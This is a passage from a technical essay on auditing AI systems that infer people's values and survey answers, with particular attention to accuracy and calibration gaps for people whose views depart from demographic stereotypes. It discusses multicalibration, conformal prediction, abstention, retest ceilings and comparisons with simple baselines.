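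That is useful for simulating a population, but it wouldn't help complete a profile, because the departures from the stereotype aren't the real person's. A system could invent a conservative view on taxes for one Democrat, miss another's real one, and still get the correlations exactly right. An audit should therefore never use over-determination as its only measure of direction. It also needs to measure accuracy on the answers that depart from the stereotype, which rises only if the system identifies who departs and on which questions.

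In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) try to learn how a person departs from the stereotype. Their method, QuirkyMind, starts with a short description of a survey respondent, such as "liberal, with an income above $100,000". It then uses some of the person's answers to train a compact representation of that person to be close to the answers they gave and far from the options they rejected. A small set of extra weights adapts the language model to use this representation.

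On questions from seven Pew surveys, the method raised average accuracy from 27–29% to 38–41% across three small models. It helped typical and atypical cases about equally. With Mistral, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 40.6% on cases classed as congruous and from 26.8% to 38.2% on incongruous ones, so the gap grew slightly, from 1.7 to 2.4 points. The classification is too broad to isolate unusual people, since it counts 61% of cases as incongruous.

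The results on politics, where Chu and colleagues report some of their largest gains, are particularly hard to trust. Qwen's accuracy was 30.8% with a spread of 23.2 points, apparently between training runs. Two runs that scored 14.4% and 47.2% would give those figures, so the training may have worked once and failed once. Llama scored 48.4% overall, but 17.9% on congruous cases and 12.3% on incongruous ones, which is impossible if the three figures describe the same test.

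Before training, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics, as they would if each gave the same answers to everyone. Mistral could then have risen to 47.2% by learning which answers are most common, without inferring much about individuals. Comparing its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, and counting how often its answers differ between people, would help settle this.

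## Checking whether stated confidence holds for atypical people

Many systems attach a confidence level to each answer they infer. Developers can use it to decide whether to fill in an answer, leave it blank or ask the person directly. Accuracy doesn't show whether this confidence is justified, as illustrated by the two models that gave view B probabilities of 70% and 95%. An audit therefore has to check confidence separately, for atypical people as well as overall.

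A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

For example, 80% of the answers it is 80% confident in should be correct. The usual measure of how far a system departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, use ten bins of equal width. To get the figure for one stratum $s$, the auditor uses only predictions about people in that stratum:

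$$\mathrm{ECE}_s = \sum_b \frac{n_{sb}}{n_s}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_{sb} - \mathrm{conf}_{sb}\big|$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of predictions in the stratum and $n_{sb}$ is how many of them are in bin $b$. The other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a system infers one answer for each of 1,000 people and is 90% confident every time:

| | People | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
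|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people | 900 | 90% | 92% | 2 points (underconfident) |
| Atypical people | 100 | 90% | 72% | 18 points (overconfident) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong about atypical people nearly three times as often as its confidence implies. The 18-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy for these people is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 27 points.

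ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so an audit should also report average confidence minus accuracy in each stratum. Low accuracy alone isn't a calibration failure. If the system had been 72% confident about atypical people, it would have made just as many mistakes, but anyone using those people's profiles would have known to be careful.

Even an ideal predictor can look overconfident, for the same reason that it can show a gap in accuracy. Take the earlier example of three normally distributed answers that all correlate at 0.5. An ideal predictor can turn each guess into a range that contains the real answer for 90% of people. For the least typical tenth, the result depends on how the auditor identifies them:

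| Answers used to sort people | Real answers inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Shown answer only | 90% |
| Sorting answer only | 85% |
| Shown and scored answers | 46% |

Checking calibration therefore requires the same precautions as checking accuracy: a separate set of answers for sorting people and a simulated ideal predictor. In this example, only overconfidence beyond 5 points would count against the system.

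### Overconfidence on unusual inputs

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether classifiers are more overconfident when an input is unusual. Their atypicality score, which is high for an input $x$ that fits none of the classes well, is

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y)$$

where $y$ is a class, such as "dog" for a photo.

The researchers grouped predictions by both confidence and atypicality. Within the same range of confidence, predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate, and therefore more overconfident. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this, because a model that is less accurate on unusual inputs can still be calibrated if it lowers its confidence to match. The pattern appeared in image classifiers, text classifiers and a small language model, all of which are now obsolete.

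One part of the evidence is weaker for auditing people. In datasets with rare classes, the researchers grouped examples by how rare their class was. This grouping depends on the correct answer, so even an ideal predictor would look overconfident on the rare classes.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved that overconfidence rises with atypicality in a simple model. The proof assumes the following:

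- The inputs are $d$ independent, normally distributed features.
- The probability of a "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\langle\beta^*, x\rangle})$, where $\beta^*$ is a list of true weights. These weights are small, so the features predict the answer only weakly.
- The classifier has the correct form and learns its weights from $n$ examples by minimising the standard logistic loss. The ratio $d/n$ is fixed and $n$ is large.

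Atypicality is then $\|x\|^2/2$, which is high for inputs far from the average. If inputs are sorted by atypicality into equally large bands, the classifier is overconfident on average, and more so in each more atypical band. Intuitively, an error in a learned weight matters more when the feature it multiplies is large. The gap widens with fewer training examples.

The result shows that overconfidence about unusual inputs can arise without biased data or a badly chosen model. The problem may be larger or smaller for survey answers, which aren't normally distributed, and for language models, which aren't logistic classifiers.

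A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a model's log probabilities by a number $\tau$ and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. A $\tau$ above 1 lowers confidence. In the example with 1,000 people, a single $\tau$ fitted to everyone would change nothing, because overall calibration is already perfect. A $\tau$ of 2.3 for atypical people would lower the model's confidence from 90% to 72%, and a $\tau$ of 0.9 for typical people would raise it from 90% to 92%.

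Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the correction vary smoothly with atypicality:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a(x))\,\log P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

The function $\phi$ is quadratic, and $S_y$ adjusts the probability of each class. The method needs only three parameters plus one per class, and it improved calibration across levels of atypicality. It can also help groups that aren't identified in the data it receives. On photos of skin conditions, its accuracy for the worst-served skin tone was 69%, without any information about skin tone. Two versions of temperature scaling, one with a separate $\tau$ for each skin tone, reached at most 63% for any group.

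### Unusual people with ordinary shown answers

An atypicality score for inputs can help only people whose answers shown to the system are unusual. The churchgoer's answers about church and taxes are ordinary, so no score based on them could show that the system's prediction about guns is doubtful.

Recalibration can't solve this problem. If the system were shown the same answers from all 1,000 people in the example, it would have to state the same confidence for everyone, and 90% would be correct. It would need their answers to another question to tell the people it is right about 92% of the time from those it is right about 72% of the time.

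The auditor can measure how much of the overconfidence is correctable by also scoring the typicality of the answers shown to the system. Suppose 40 of the 100 atypical people gave unusual shown answers, and the system was right 60% of the time for those 40 and 80% of the time for the other 60. A developer could train the system to be less confident when the shown answers are unusual. The other 60 people would still get predictions that are 10 points overconfident, and they would benefit only if the system asked them something else.

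### Tests on individual opinions

A model can be well calibrated on a broad benchmark but badly calibrated for one group. Jev is a commercial "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. On nearly 11,000 questions, mostly on knowledge, reasoning and similar tasks, Duan and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.3 points for Jev and 13.1 for GPT-6-Sol.

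Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev on American opinion surveys from 2017 to 2021. One question asked whether men and women are similar in their workplace abilities:

| What Jev knew about the respondent | Jev's probability of "similar" | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the survey population | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| A man who says traditional values don't describe him well | 80.7% | 78.0% |
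| A man who says traditional values describe him well | 16.0% | 56.3% |
| A woman who says traditional values describe her well | 19.7% | 62.4% |

For traditional men, Jev's best guess would be that they see men and women as different. It would be 84% confident but right for only 44% of them, which makes it 40 points overconfident. Over-determination is so strong here that most traditional men are exceptions to Jev's guess. Giving Jev the survey's dates didn't solve the problem. In other comparisons, knowing one of a person's answers improved Jev's predictions. Wu and Xiao chose their questions selectively and tested one version of one model, so we can't tell from their study how common such errors are.

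Calibration on single answers also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for combinations of answers, which matter most for people with cross-cutting values. Wu and Xiao had Jev complete several answers in sequence, treating its earlier guesses as the person's real answers. It estimated that 16.1% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the real share was 28.0%.

They also found a check that needs no additional survey data. If a model's probabilities are consistent, the order in which it fills in answers shouldn't matter. On three questions about race, reversing the order of two of them moved 11.9% of the probability to different combinations of answers, so at least one order must put about 6% or more of the probability on the wrong combinations, whatever people really think. An auditor can run this check on any system that uses its earlier guesses to make later ones, though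 a system can pass it and still be wrong.

*Probable but Not Valid* tested 14 decision models on 100 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work. For each employee, the models received a profile with facts such as age, education and position. The probabilities they gave for each person's answers scored 6–55% worse than a baseline that gave everyone the answer frequencies of other respondents. The models' average forecasts were inaccurate, and some models also exaggerated the differences between people.

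Asking a generative model the same question repeatedly gave even worse probabilities. Across 31 such models, the median entropy of the repeated answers was 0.32 nats, about the same as a 90–10 split between two options. Real respondents' answers had an entropy of 1.36 nats, close to that of an even split between four options. A system that measures confidence by how often a model repeats the same answer could therefore be very overconfident.

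Blending each decision model's probabilities with the population frequencies largely removed the deficit, but the best blends gave the model a weight of only 5–25%. The blended forecasts are better calibrated but not much more specific to the individual. A person with a view that 3% of the population holds would still get a probability close to 3% for that view.

Other recent studies also show that overconfidence about individuals is still common. When Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities, the models' scores at best tied those of simple statistical baselines. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model predicted people's likes in Luxembourgish data with 53.6% accuracy and an ECE of 20 points. Always stating a probability of 50% would have scored better on squared error. These studies report averages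 over respondents or broad groups, so they don't show how much worse overconfidence is for people with unusual combinations of values.

### Guarantees for groups and individuals

One way to strengthen the requirement is to demand calibration within many overlapping groups at once, such as churchgoers, people who want lower taxes and people who fit both descriptions. This is called multicalibration. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of groups, the condition is

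$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = c,\; x \in g) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, trace the method to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). It repeatedly adjusts a model's predictions until they are calibrated in every group. Hullman and colleagues say it needs too much data to be practical when a question has even a moderately large number of options.

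Another approach is to replace the single guess with a set of answers that should contain the real one, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction does this as follows:

1. Set aside some people whose real answers are known.
2. For each of them, calculate how badly the real answer fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
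4. For a new person, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

A 90% conformal prediction set has at least a 90% chance of containing a new person's real answer if that person comes from the same population as the people used for calibration. The guarantee is an average over people, so coverage could still be 92% for typical people and 72% for atypical ones. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction for a 22-part personality profile that a system infers from conversation. The target was 90% coverage, and the system achieved 92.1–97.6%. The thresholds depend on the trait and the stage of the conversation but not on the kind of person, so coverage could still be lower for people with unusual profiles.

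Setting a separate threshold for each group is an obvious remedy, but small groups make it unreliable. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tried it on 4,591 Americans' expectations about the impact of AI, with 12 groups defined by race and education. They repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data. Their results for the strongest predictor were:

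| Threshold | Overall coverage | Average gap between best- and worst-covered groups | Average size of set, out of 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 90.5% | 13.5 points | 3.24 |
| Separate for each group | 90.8% | 14.7 points | 3.28 |
| Separate, but pulled toward the common threshold | 90.6% | 13.3 points | 3.25 |

Much of the 13.5-point gap is probably noise. Some groups had fewer than 50 people in each test. With groups of these sizes, chance would typically produce a gap of about 12 points even if true coverage were 90% in every group. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups, the averages ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. An auditor comparing coverage between strata should also calculate the gap expected by chance.

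The same lack of data makes separate thresholds unstable. The third row of the table uses a weighted average of each group's own threshold and the common one, with a weight of $n_g/(n_g+50)$ on the group's own threshold for a group of $n_g$ people. This partial pooling limited the harm from unstable thresholds but did not clearly reduce the gap. The sets were also too large to be very useful, averaging more than three of the five possible answers.

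Separate thresholds can work better when data are plentiful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two standard types of prediction set on a large collection of photos, and both fell short of 95% coverage for atypical inputs. Setting separate thresholds by confidence and atypicality improved coverage in the groups that had fallen short. Average set size fell from 21.3 to 15.6 labels with one method and rose from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

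Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every possible set of shown answers:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Foygel Barber and colleagues that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that its stated confidence holds for every particular set of answers. A method could always include the real answer by listing every option, but that would give no information about the person. Useful methods can't offer the guarantee because most detailed inputs occur only once. If nobody else has given the same 30 answers, we can't rule out from the data that people who give them respond differently to the next question.

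Partial guarantees are possible for groups that the developer specifies in advance. Hullman and colleagues mention work on this by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, among others. A developer could therefore aim for 90% coverage among people who give a rare pair of shown answers, if there are enough such people. But the groups have to be defined by information available to the system, so neither this guarantee nor multicalibration can protect people whose unusual values don't appear in their shown answers.

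### How many people each stratum needs

ECE is biased upward in small samples because it takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so random errors can't cancel out. If a system is perfectly calibrated, $n$ predictions fall evenly into $B$ bins, and accuracy is about $p$ in each bin, the expected result is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here is what this gives for ten bins, 20 scored answers per person and an accuracy of 80%:

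| People in the stratum | ECE of a perfectly calibrated system |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points |

With 900 typical and 100 atypical people, a perfectly fair system would appear three times as badly calibrated for the atypical people. The true bias can be even larger, because the formula treats a person's answers as independent, but a system that infers someone's values wrongly will tend to mispredict several of their answers.

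The auditor can correct for this bias by calculating ECE for many random groups of 100 typical people and comparing the results with the atypical stratum's ECE. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias. Average confidence minus accuracy avoids it, but can be near zero even when the system is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

If that difference has a standard deviation of 15 points between people, the auditor needs about 35 people to estimate the stratum's average to within 5 points with 95% confidence, about 96 for 3 points, and about 216 for 2 points. Checking only high-confidence answers takes more people. If each person has just two answers with a stated confidence of 90%, the auditor needs at least 70 people for a margin of 5 points and 190 for a margin of 3.

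### When to ask, show a range or leave a blank

If a wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as a blank, the system should fill in an answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $1 - 1/w$, which is 75% for $w = 4$.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) uses the same threshold for a digital twin that answers surveys on behalf of crowd workers. The twin answered 51.1% of questions itself and left the rest to the worker. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

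This rule fails if the stated confidence is wrong for some people. In the example with 1,000 people, the system always states 90% confidence, so it would fill in every answer at a 75% threshold. Atypical people would be better off with blanks, because the system is right about only 72% of them.

If a reply would resolve the uncertainty, asking is usually better than leaving a blank. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being asked, suggests choosing the question by the source of the uncertainty. The assistant could ask about the person's general preference if its prediction relies mainly on what other people prefer, or about the situation if it already knows the preference but the situation is unclear. For the churchgoer, the system should ask about gun laws instead of inferring his view from other churchgoers.

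A range suits graded questions when the system has some information but not enough for a precise guess. The system could store "3 to 5" for the importance of tradition, so an assistant could avoid assuming the person is either indifferent or devout. A blank is better when there is little evidence and the person doesn't want to answer more questions.

The assistant also has to avoid filling in a blank field with its own guess. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) prompts the model to use neutral defaults and not to assume preferences that the user never discussed. A default that seems neutral may still be the majority's preference, so an auditor should check how the assistant behaves when a field is empty.

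Blanks can make a system look more accurate while widening the gap between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found for classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. To detect this, the auditor should record the guesses that the system would have made in place of the blanks. Here is an imaginary result:

| | Typical people | Atypical people |
|---|---|---|
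| Accuracy if the system fills in everything | 80% | 60% |
| Share of answers left blank | 20% | 30% |
| Accuracy on the remaining answers | 88% | 62% |
| Share of withheld guesses that were wrong | 52% | 45% |

Leaving blanks works well for typical people, since 52% of the guesses the system withholds about them are wrong, compared with 20% of all guesses about them. For atypical people, the figures are 45% and 40%, so the system withholds guesses almost at random. Withholding removes 30% of an atypical person's profile and makes the remaining guesses only two points more accurate, and the accuracy gap between the two groups widens from 20 points to 26.

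*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method for adjusting an existing classifier to meet limits on both abstention and unfairness. Equal rates of blanks wouldn't be enough here, because the blanks in the example are also badly placed for atypical people. Those people may need more blanks than others, as long as the blanks replace wrong guesses.

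Extra questions can be especially useful for people with unusual preferences. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a web agent's questions raised its usefulness score by 0.531 for users with combinations of preferences it hadn't encountered before, compared with 0.400 for ordinary test users. But more questions don't always improve calibration. In *Whom to Query for What* (2026), which compared ways of questioning groups of survey respondents, one method that imputed missing answers often became less well calibrated over successive rounds.

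An auditor should therefore count the questions each stratum receives, then measure error and calibration before and after the extra questions, using the same scored answers both times. If atypical people answer 14 questions and typical people answer 8, but the six extra answers don't improve atypical people's profiles, the system is taking more of their time without benefit. For ranges, the auditor should report both coverage and width, because a range of 1 to 6 on a six-point scale always contains the person's answer but gives no information about it.

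## Finding the cause of a gap: unstable answers, too little information or a faulty model

A system can get an atypical person's answer wrong because the person would answer differently next month, because the answers it was shown contain too little information about the person's views, or because it uses those answers badly. An audit should separate these causes, since each needs a different remedy. For example, retraining the model won't help the churchgoer if the system gets his answer wrong because it never asked him about guns.

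For graded answers and squared error, the three parts add up exactly. Write a person's answer as $y = T + \epsilon$, where $T$ is the person's average answer over many repeated surveys and $\epsilon$ is the part that varies from one survey to the next. If the system receives the shown answers $a$ and guesses $f(a)$, its average error over the population is

$$E\big[(y-f(a))^2\big] = E[\epsilon^2] \;+\; E\big[(T-m(a))^2\big] \;+\; E\big[(m(a)-f(a))^2\big]$$

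Here $m(a)$ is the average of $T$ among people who give the shown answers $a$, which is the best possible guess of $T$ from those answers. The terms on the right are the errors from instability, missing information and the model. The formula assumes that $\epsilon$ averages zero whatever the person's stable views and shown answers are.

An auditor can estimate each part as follows:

- **Instability:** ask people the same questions twice and take half the mean squared difference between their two answers. It is half because both answers contain noise.
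- **Missing information:** take the error of the simulated ideal predictor and subtract the part due to instability.
- **Model:** take the system's error and subtract the ideal predictor's.

Within a single stratum the last two terms of the formula can overlap, but these subtractions still add up. Here is an imaginary result:

| Source of squared error | Typical people | Atypical people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
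| Instability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Missing information | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

In this case, a better model could remove more than half of the gap without asking anyone another question. The split between causes is only as accurate as the joint model behind the ideal predictor, so it also helps to test for each cause separately.

### Retest ceilings

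A retest ceiling is how accurately a person's earlier answers predict their later answers to the same questions. In the Twin-2K-500 data, Toubia and colleagues found that people's repeated answers matched their earlier ones with 81.72% accuracy. The digital twins reached 71.72%, which they report as about 88% of the ceiling.

That share overstates how well the twins perform, because random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of the ceiling. The twins cover 56% of the distance from random guessing to the ceiling, which is a more informative measure.

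Dividing by the ceiling is most dangerous when an auditor compares groups. Suppose a system fills in yes/no answers with these results:

| | Typical people | Atypical people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 62% |
| Retest ceiling | 88% | 70% |
| Accuracy divided by ceiling | 89% | 89% |
| Share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling | 74% | 60% |

An atypical person's profile has 38 wrong answers in every 100, compared with 22 for a typical person. The last row shows that the system also achieves less of what is possible for atypical people. The third row is therefore misleading on its own, because it suggests that the system serves both groups equally well.

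Another problem is that the retest ceiling isn't a true upper limit. If someone would say "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two of their answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, yet a system that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. If every answer in a stratum is equally unstable and two answers match with probability $r$, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

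For the two groups in the table, this gives limits of 94% and 82%. Dividing by these limits instead gives 83% for typical people and 76% for atypical people, so the groups no longer look equal. At the other extreme, if some answers are perfectly stable and the rest are coin flips, the limit is the retest ceiling. A single retest can't show where the true limit falls between these extremes.

The ceiling for atypical people can also come out too low. If the auditor uses the same answers to label people atypical and to measure retest stability, some people will be labeled atypical because they answered a question by mistake. They usually won't repeat the mistake on the retest, so the group's answers will look less stable than they are. The auditor can prevent this by using separate answers to sort people. A question that doesn't fit a person's view can also make their answers look unstable.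 Someone who would let children inherit the family home but not a company may waver between "yes" and "no" on inheritance even though their view is stable.

Small samples also make the ceiling uncertain. If the atypical stratum has 50 people and their individual retest scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for a 70% ceiling runs from about 66% to 74%. The system's accuracy of 62% could then be from 84% to 94% of the ceiling.

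An audit should therefore report both raw accuracy and the ceiling for each stratum, never just the ratio of the two. A low ceiling is a reason to investigate the questions and the respondents before concluding that more accurate predictions were impossible.

### How much of public opinion is unstable

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) measured how much people's political answers change when little has happened. It used a survey that asked Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014 and again in late February. Of the 1,137 people who took the survey in January, 513 took it again in February.

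Their model is essentially the three-part equation for repeated surveys that Broockman and Lauderdale use. For question $j$, call the variances of the ideological part, the stable departure from it and the changing part $\beta_j^2$, $\omega_j^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. The share due to ideology is then

$$\frac{\beta_j^2}{\beta_j^2+\omega_j^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

and the other shares follow in the same way. The averages over the 13 questions were as follows, with the middle column calculated by subtraction in all rows but the first:

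| | Ideology | Stable idiosyncrasy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, with two ideological dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| People with low political knowledge | 12% | 37% | 51% |
| People with high political knowledge | 23% | 39% | 38% |

Ideology accounted for roughly a seventh of the variation, stable idiosyncrasy for three sevenths and instability for three sevenths. A single left–right score can therefore account for only about a quarter of the stable variation in people's opinions. A system that infers views from such a score will miss most of a person's stable views, and the remedy is to ask about more topics.

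The causes differ by question. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from a person's general ideology. Views on unions were both hard to predict and unstable. A system could be equally inaccurate on immigration and unions, but asking people directly would help much more with immigration.

When Lauderdale and colleagues analysed only the first survey, they attributed nearly the same share of the variation to ideology but couldn't separate the rest into real opinions and noise. An auditor with only one survey might dismiss that remaining 86% as noise, when about half of it consists of real opinions.

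Politicians are much more ideological than citizens. On the issues the researchers could compare, ideology explained 55% of the variation in views among state legislators and 15% among citizens. This supports the earlier worry about adaptive questionnaires that use a map built from candidates' answers. Such a map will overstate how well one of a voter's views predicts another.

The study used only two surveys, so we can't tell a real change of mind from an unstable answer, although six weeks is a short time for many people to change their minds. A third survey would help, because real change makes answers from consecutive surveys more alike than answers from the first and third. The people who returned for the second survey also knew more about politics than those who didn't, so the true share of instability is probably higher. The results are averages over all respondents, so they don't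 show whether people with unusual combinations of values give less stable answers.

*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on repeated surveys in Britain, argues that many citizens hold meaningful opinions in combinations that ideology doesn't explain, and that these opinions affect their political choices. It also accepts that ideology and the lack of any real opinion each explain an important part of public opinion.

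### Careless answers and the filters that remove sincere people

People who click at random can create a gap that has nothing to do with unusual values. Suppose a system is 78% accurate for every attentive person, and 20 of the 100 people in the atypical stratum clicked at random. The system can't do better than 50% for those 20 on yes/no questions, so accuracy in the stratum falls to 72.4%, a gap of 5.6 points.

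Survey researchers often look for careless respondents with person-fit statistics, which measure how probable someone's answers are under a model of how answers usually go together. They treat very improbable answers as a sign of carelessness. Doing so in this audit would be a serious mistake, because the audit uses the same quantity, called surprisal, to define who is atypical.

In the population with views A and B, 80% of people hold both views or neither, so a filter that removes the least probable patterns will remove everyone who sincerely holds only one. It will remove only half of the random clickers, because the other half will give matching answers by chance.

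Filtering by consistency is better but can still be unfair. Suppose an auditor repeats 20 yes/no questions and keeps the people who give the same answer at least 15 times. Only 2% of random clickers would pass. People with an 88% chance of repeating each answer would pass 97% of the time, but people with a 70% chance would pass only 42% of the time. If typical and atypical people have the retest ceilings in the earlier example, this filter discards more than half of the atypical people. It also passes anyone who always clicks the first option.

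The safest checks don't depend on which opinions usually go together. An auditor can record implausibly fast answers, insert an instruction such as "choose the second option here", and look for logical contradictions, like wanting to both abolish the minimum wage and raise it. Even these checks can remove sincere people who misread one question, so no one should be excluded for a single failure. The auditor should set the exclusion rule in advance, report how many people it removes from each stratum, and give the gap with and without them.

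### Plotting error against the number of shown answers

The simplest test for missing information is to give the system more answers and see whether its error falls. The auditor does this separately for each stratum, with the same people and the same scored questions at every step. Here are two imaginary systems that serve typical people equally well:

| Shown answers | Error, typical people | Error, atypical people, system that learns | Error, atypical people, system that doesn't |
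|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| 20 | 23% | 31% | 40% |
| 40 | 21% | 26% | 40% |

Both systems have a 12-point gap when shown five answers. With 40 answers, the gap shrinks to 5 points for the system that learns, so its atypical users mainly needed to be asked more questions. The other system's gap grows to 19 points. Before attributing that to a faulty model, the auditor has to check that the extra answers were relevant, since 40 answers about taxes might reveal little about someone's views on religion. Comparing each system's curve with the retest ceiling also helps, because a curve that levels off near the ceiling has little room left to improve.

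Accuracy doesn't always improve as soon as a model receives more of a person's answers. In one configuration of the German test by Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 was 70.6% accurate with demographics alone and still 70.6% accurate after 182 more answers. Accuracy then rose to 73.2%, 75.4% and 76.2% with three further batches of that size. An auditor who had stopped after the first batch might have concluded that the model couldn't use people's answers. With no information about the person, the model was right 65–66% of the time, so the benefit of personal information grew from about 4 percentage points to about 11.

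Dong and colleagues tested how quickly reward models adapt to a new user, given that user's preferences on 30, 100 or 300 pairs of chatbot answers. GPO was nearly as accurate as models trained on a user's full data. Another method, which used the model of the existing user with the most similar preferences, did only slightly better than a standard reward model that ignores who the user is.

The result for borrowed models suggests that they may be less accurate for people with unusual combinations of values, because their nearest match will usually be further away than a typical person's. The result for GPO is encouraging, but it is an average over new users. In later experiments by Zhao and colleagues on a related dataset, GPO predicted only 34% of the minority's choices correctly. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a method can look fast on average and still fail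 a minority, so each stratum needs its own curve.

The users in this test were also simulated, and their answers never changed. With real people, part of the error comes from unstable answers, and showing more answers will not remove that part.

### Comparing the system with simpler predictors

To test the model itself, an auditor can compare it with predictors that should be easy to beat:

- The same system with no information about the person.
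- The same system with only the person's demographics.
- A simple statistical model, such as a regression or a vote among the most similar respondents, fitted to the same shown answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran comparisons of the first two kinds. They invited participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, based on that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, and the correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people on the same question:

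| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general predictions of how people respond. Adding hundreds of each person's own answers raised the score by only 0.014, and the difference between full information and demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. An audit that reported only the 0.748 would be very misleading about how much the system had inferred about each person.

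The correlation improved more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. With demographics only, the model might predict 3 for both. With full information, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the model now ranks the two people correctly. Both measures matter for value profiles, since an assistant can correctly rank people by how religious they are and still be wrong about how religious each person is.

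The twins' answers also stayed close to the demographics-only answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from these by 0.132 on average and from the real person's answers by 0.252. This could mean that the model neglected personal information, or that the earlier answers contained little information about the new questions.

A simple statistical model can help decide between these explanations. If it predicts better than the system from the same shown answers, the system failed to use information it had. The vote among similar respondents that beat GPT-4o on the World Values Survey is an example, although it could draw on more of each person's answers and on thousands of other people. A system that beats the simple model could still be failing to use the information, because a simple model fitted to everyone may also predict poorly for people with unusual combinations.

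Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, but the twins' results remained weak, with a best overall accuracy of 0.752 and correlation of 0.232. The German study used small open models but reached correlations as high as 0.59. Its scored questions came from the same household survey as the answers shown to the model, so the two were probably more closely related than in the twin study. This suggests that missing information explains part of the twins' weak result.

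Interviews may supply better information than questionnaires. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise a study in which Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On questions from the General Social Survey, the simulations' accuracy was 0.83 of the retest ceiling with the interview alone, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics only. These figures share the weakness of all ratios to a retest ceiling. Peng and colleagues add that the data aren't public, so it's hard to tell how much the interviews had already covered the questions that were later scored.

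Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with moderate political views. Part of this gap could come from the measure, since middling answers are easy to predict on a graded scale. The analysis also grouped people by single characteristics, so it didn't test whether accuracy is lower for people with unusual combinations of values. An auditor who finds a similar gap should check whether it remains when the model receives no information about the person. If the gap is just as large, personal information isn't the cause.

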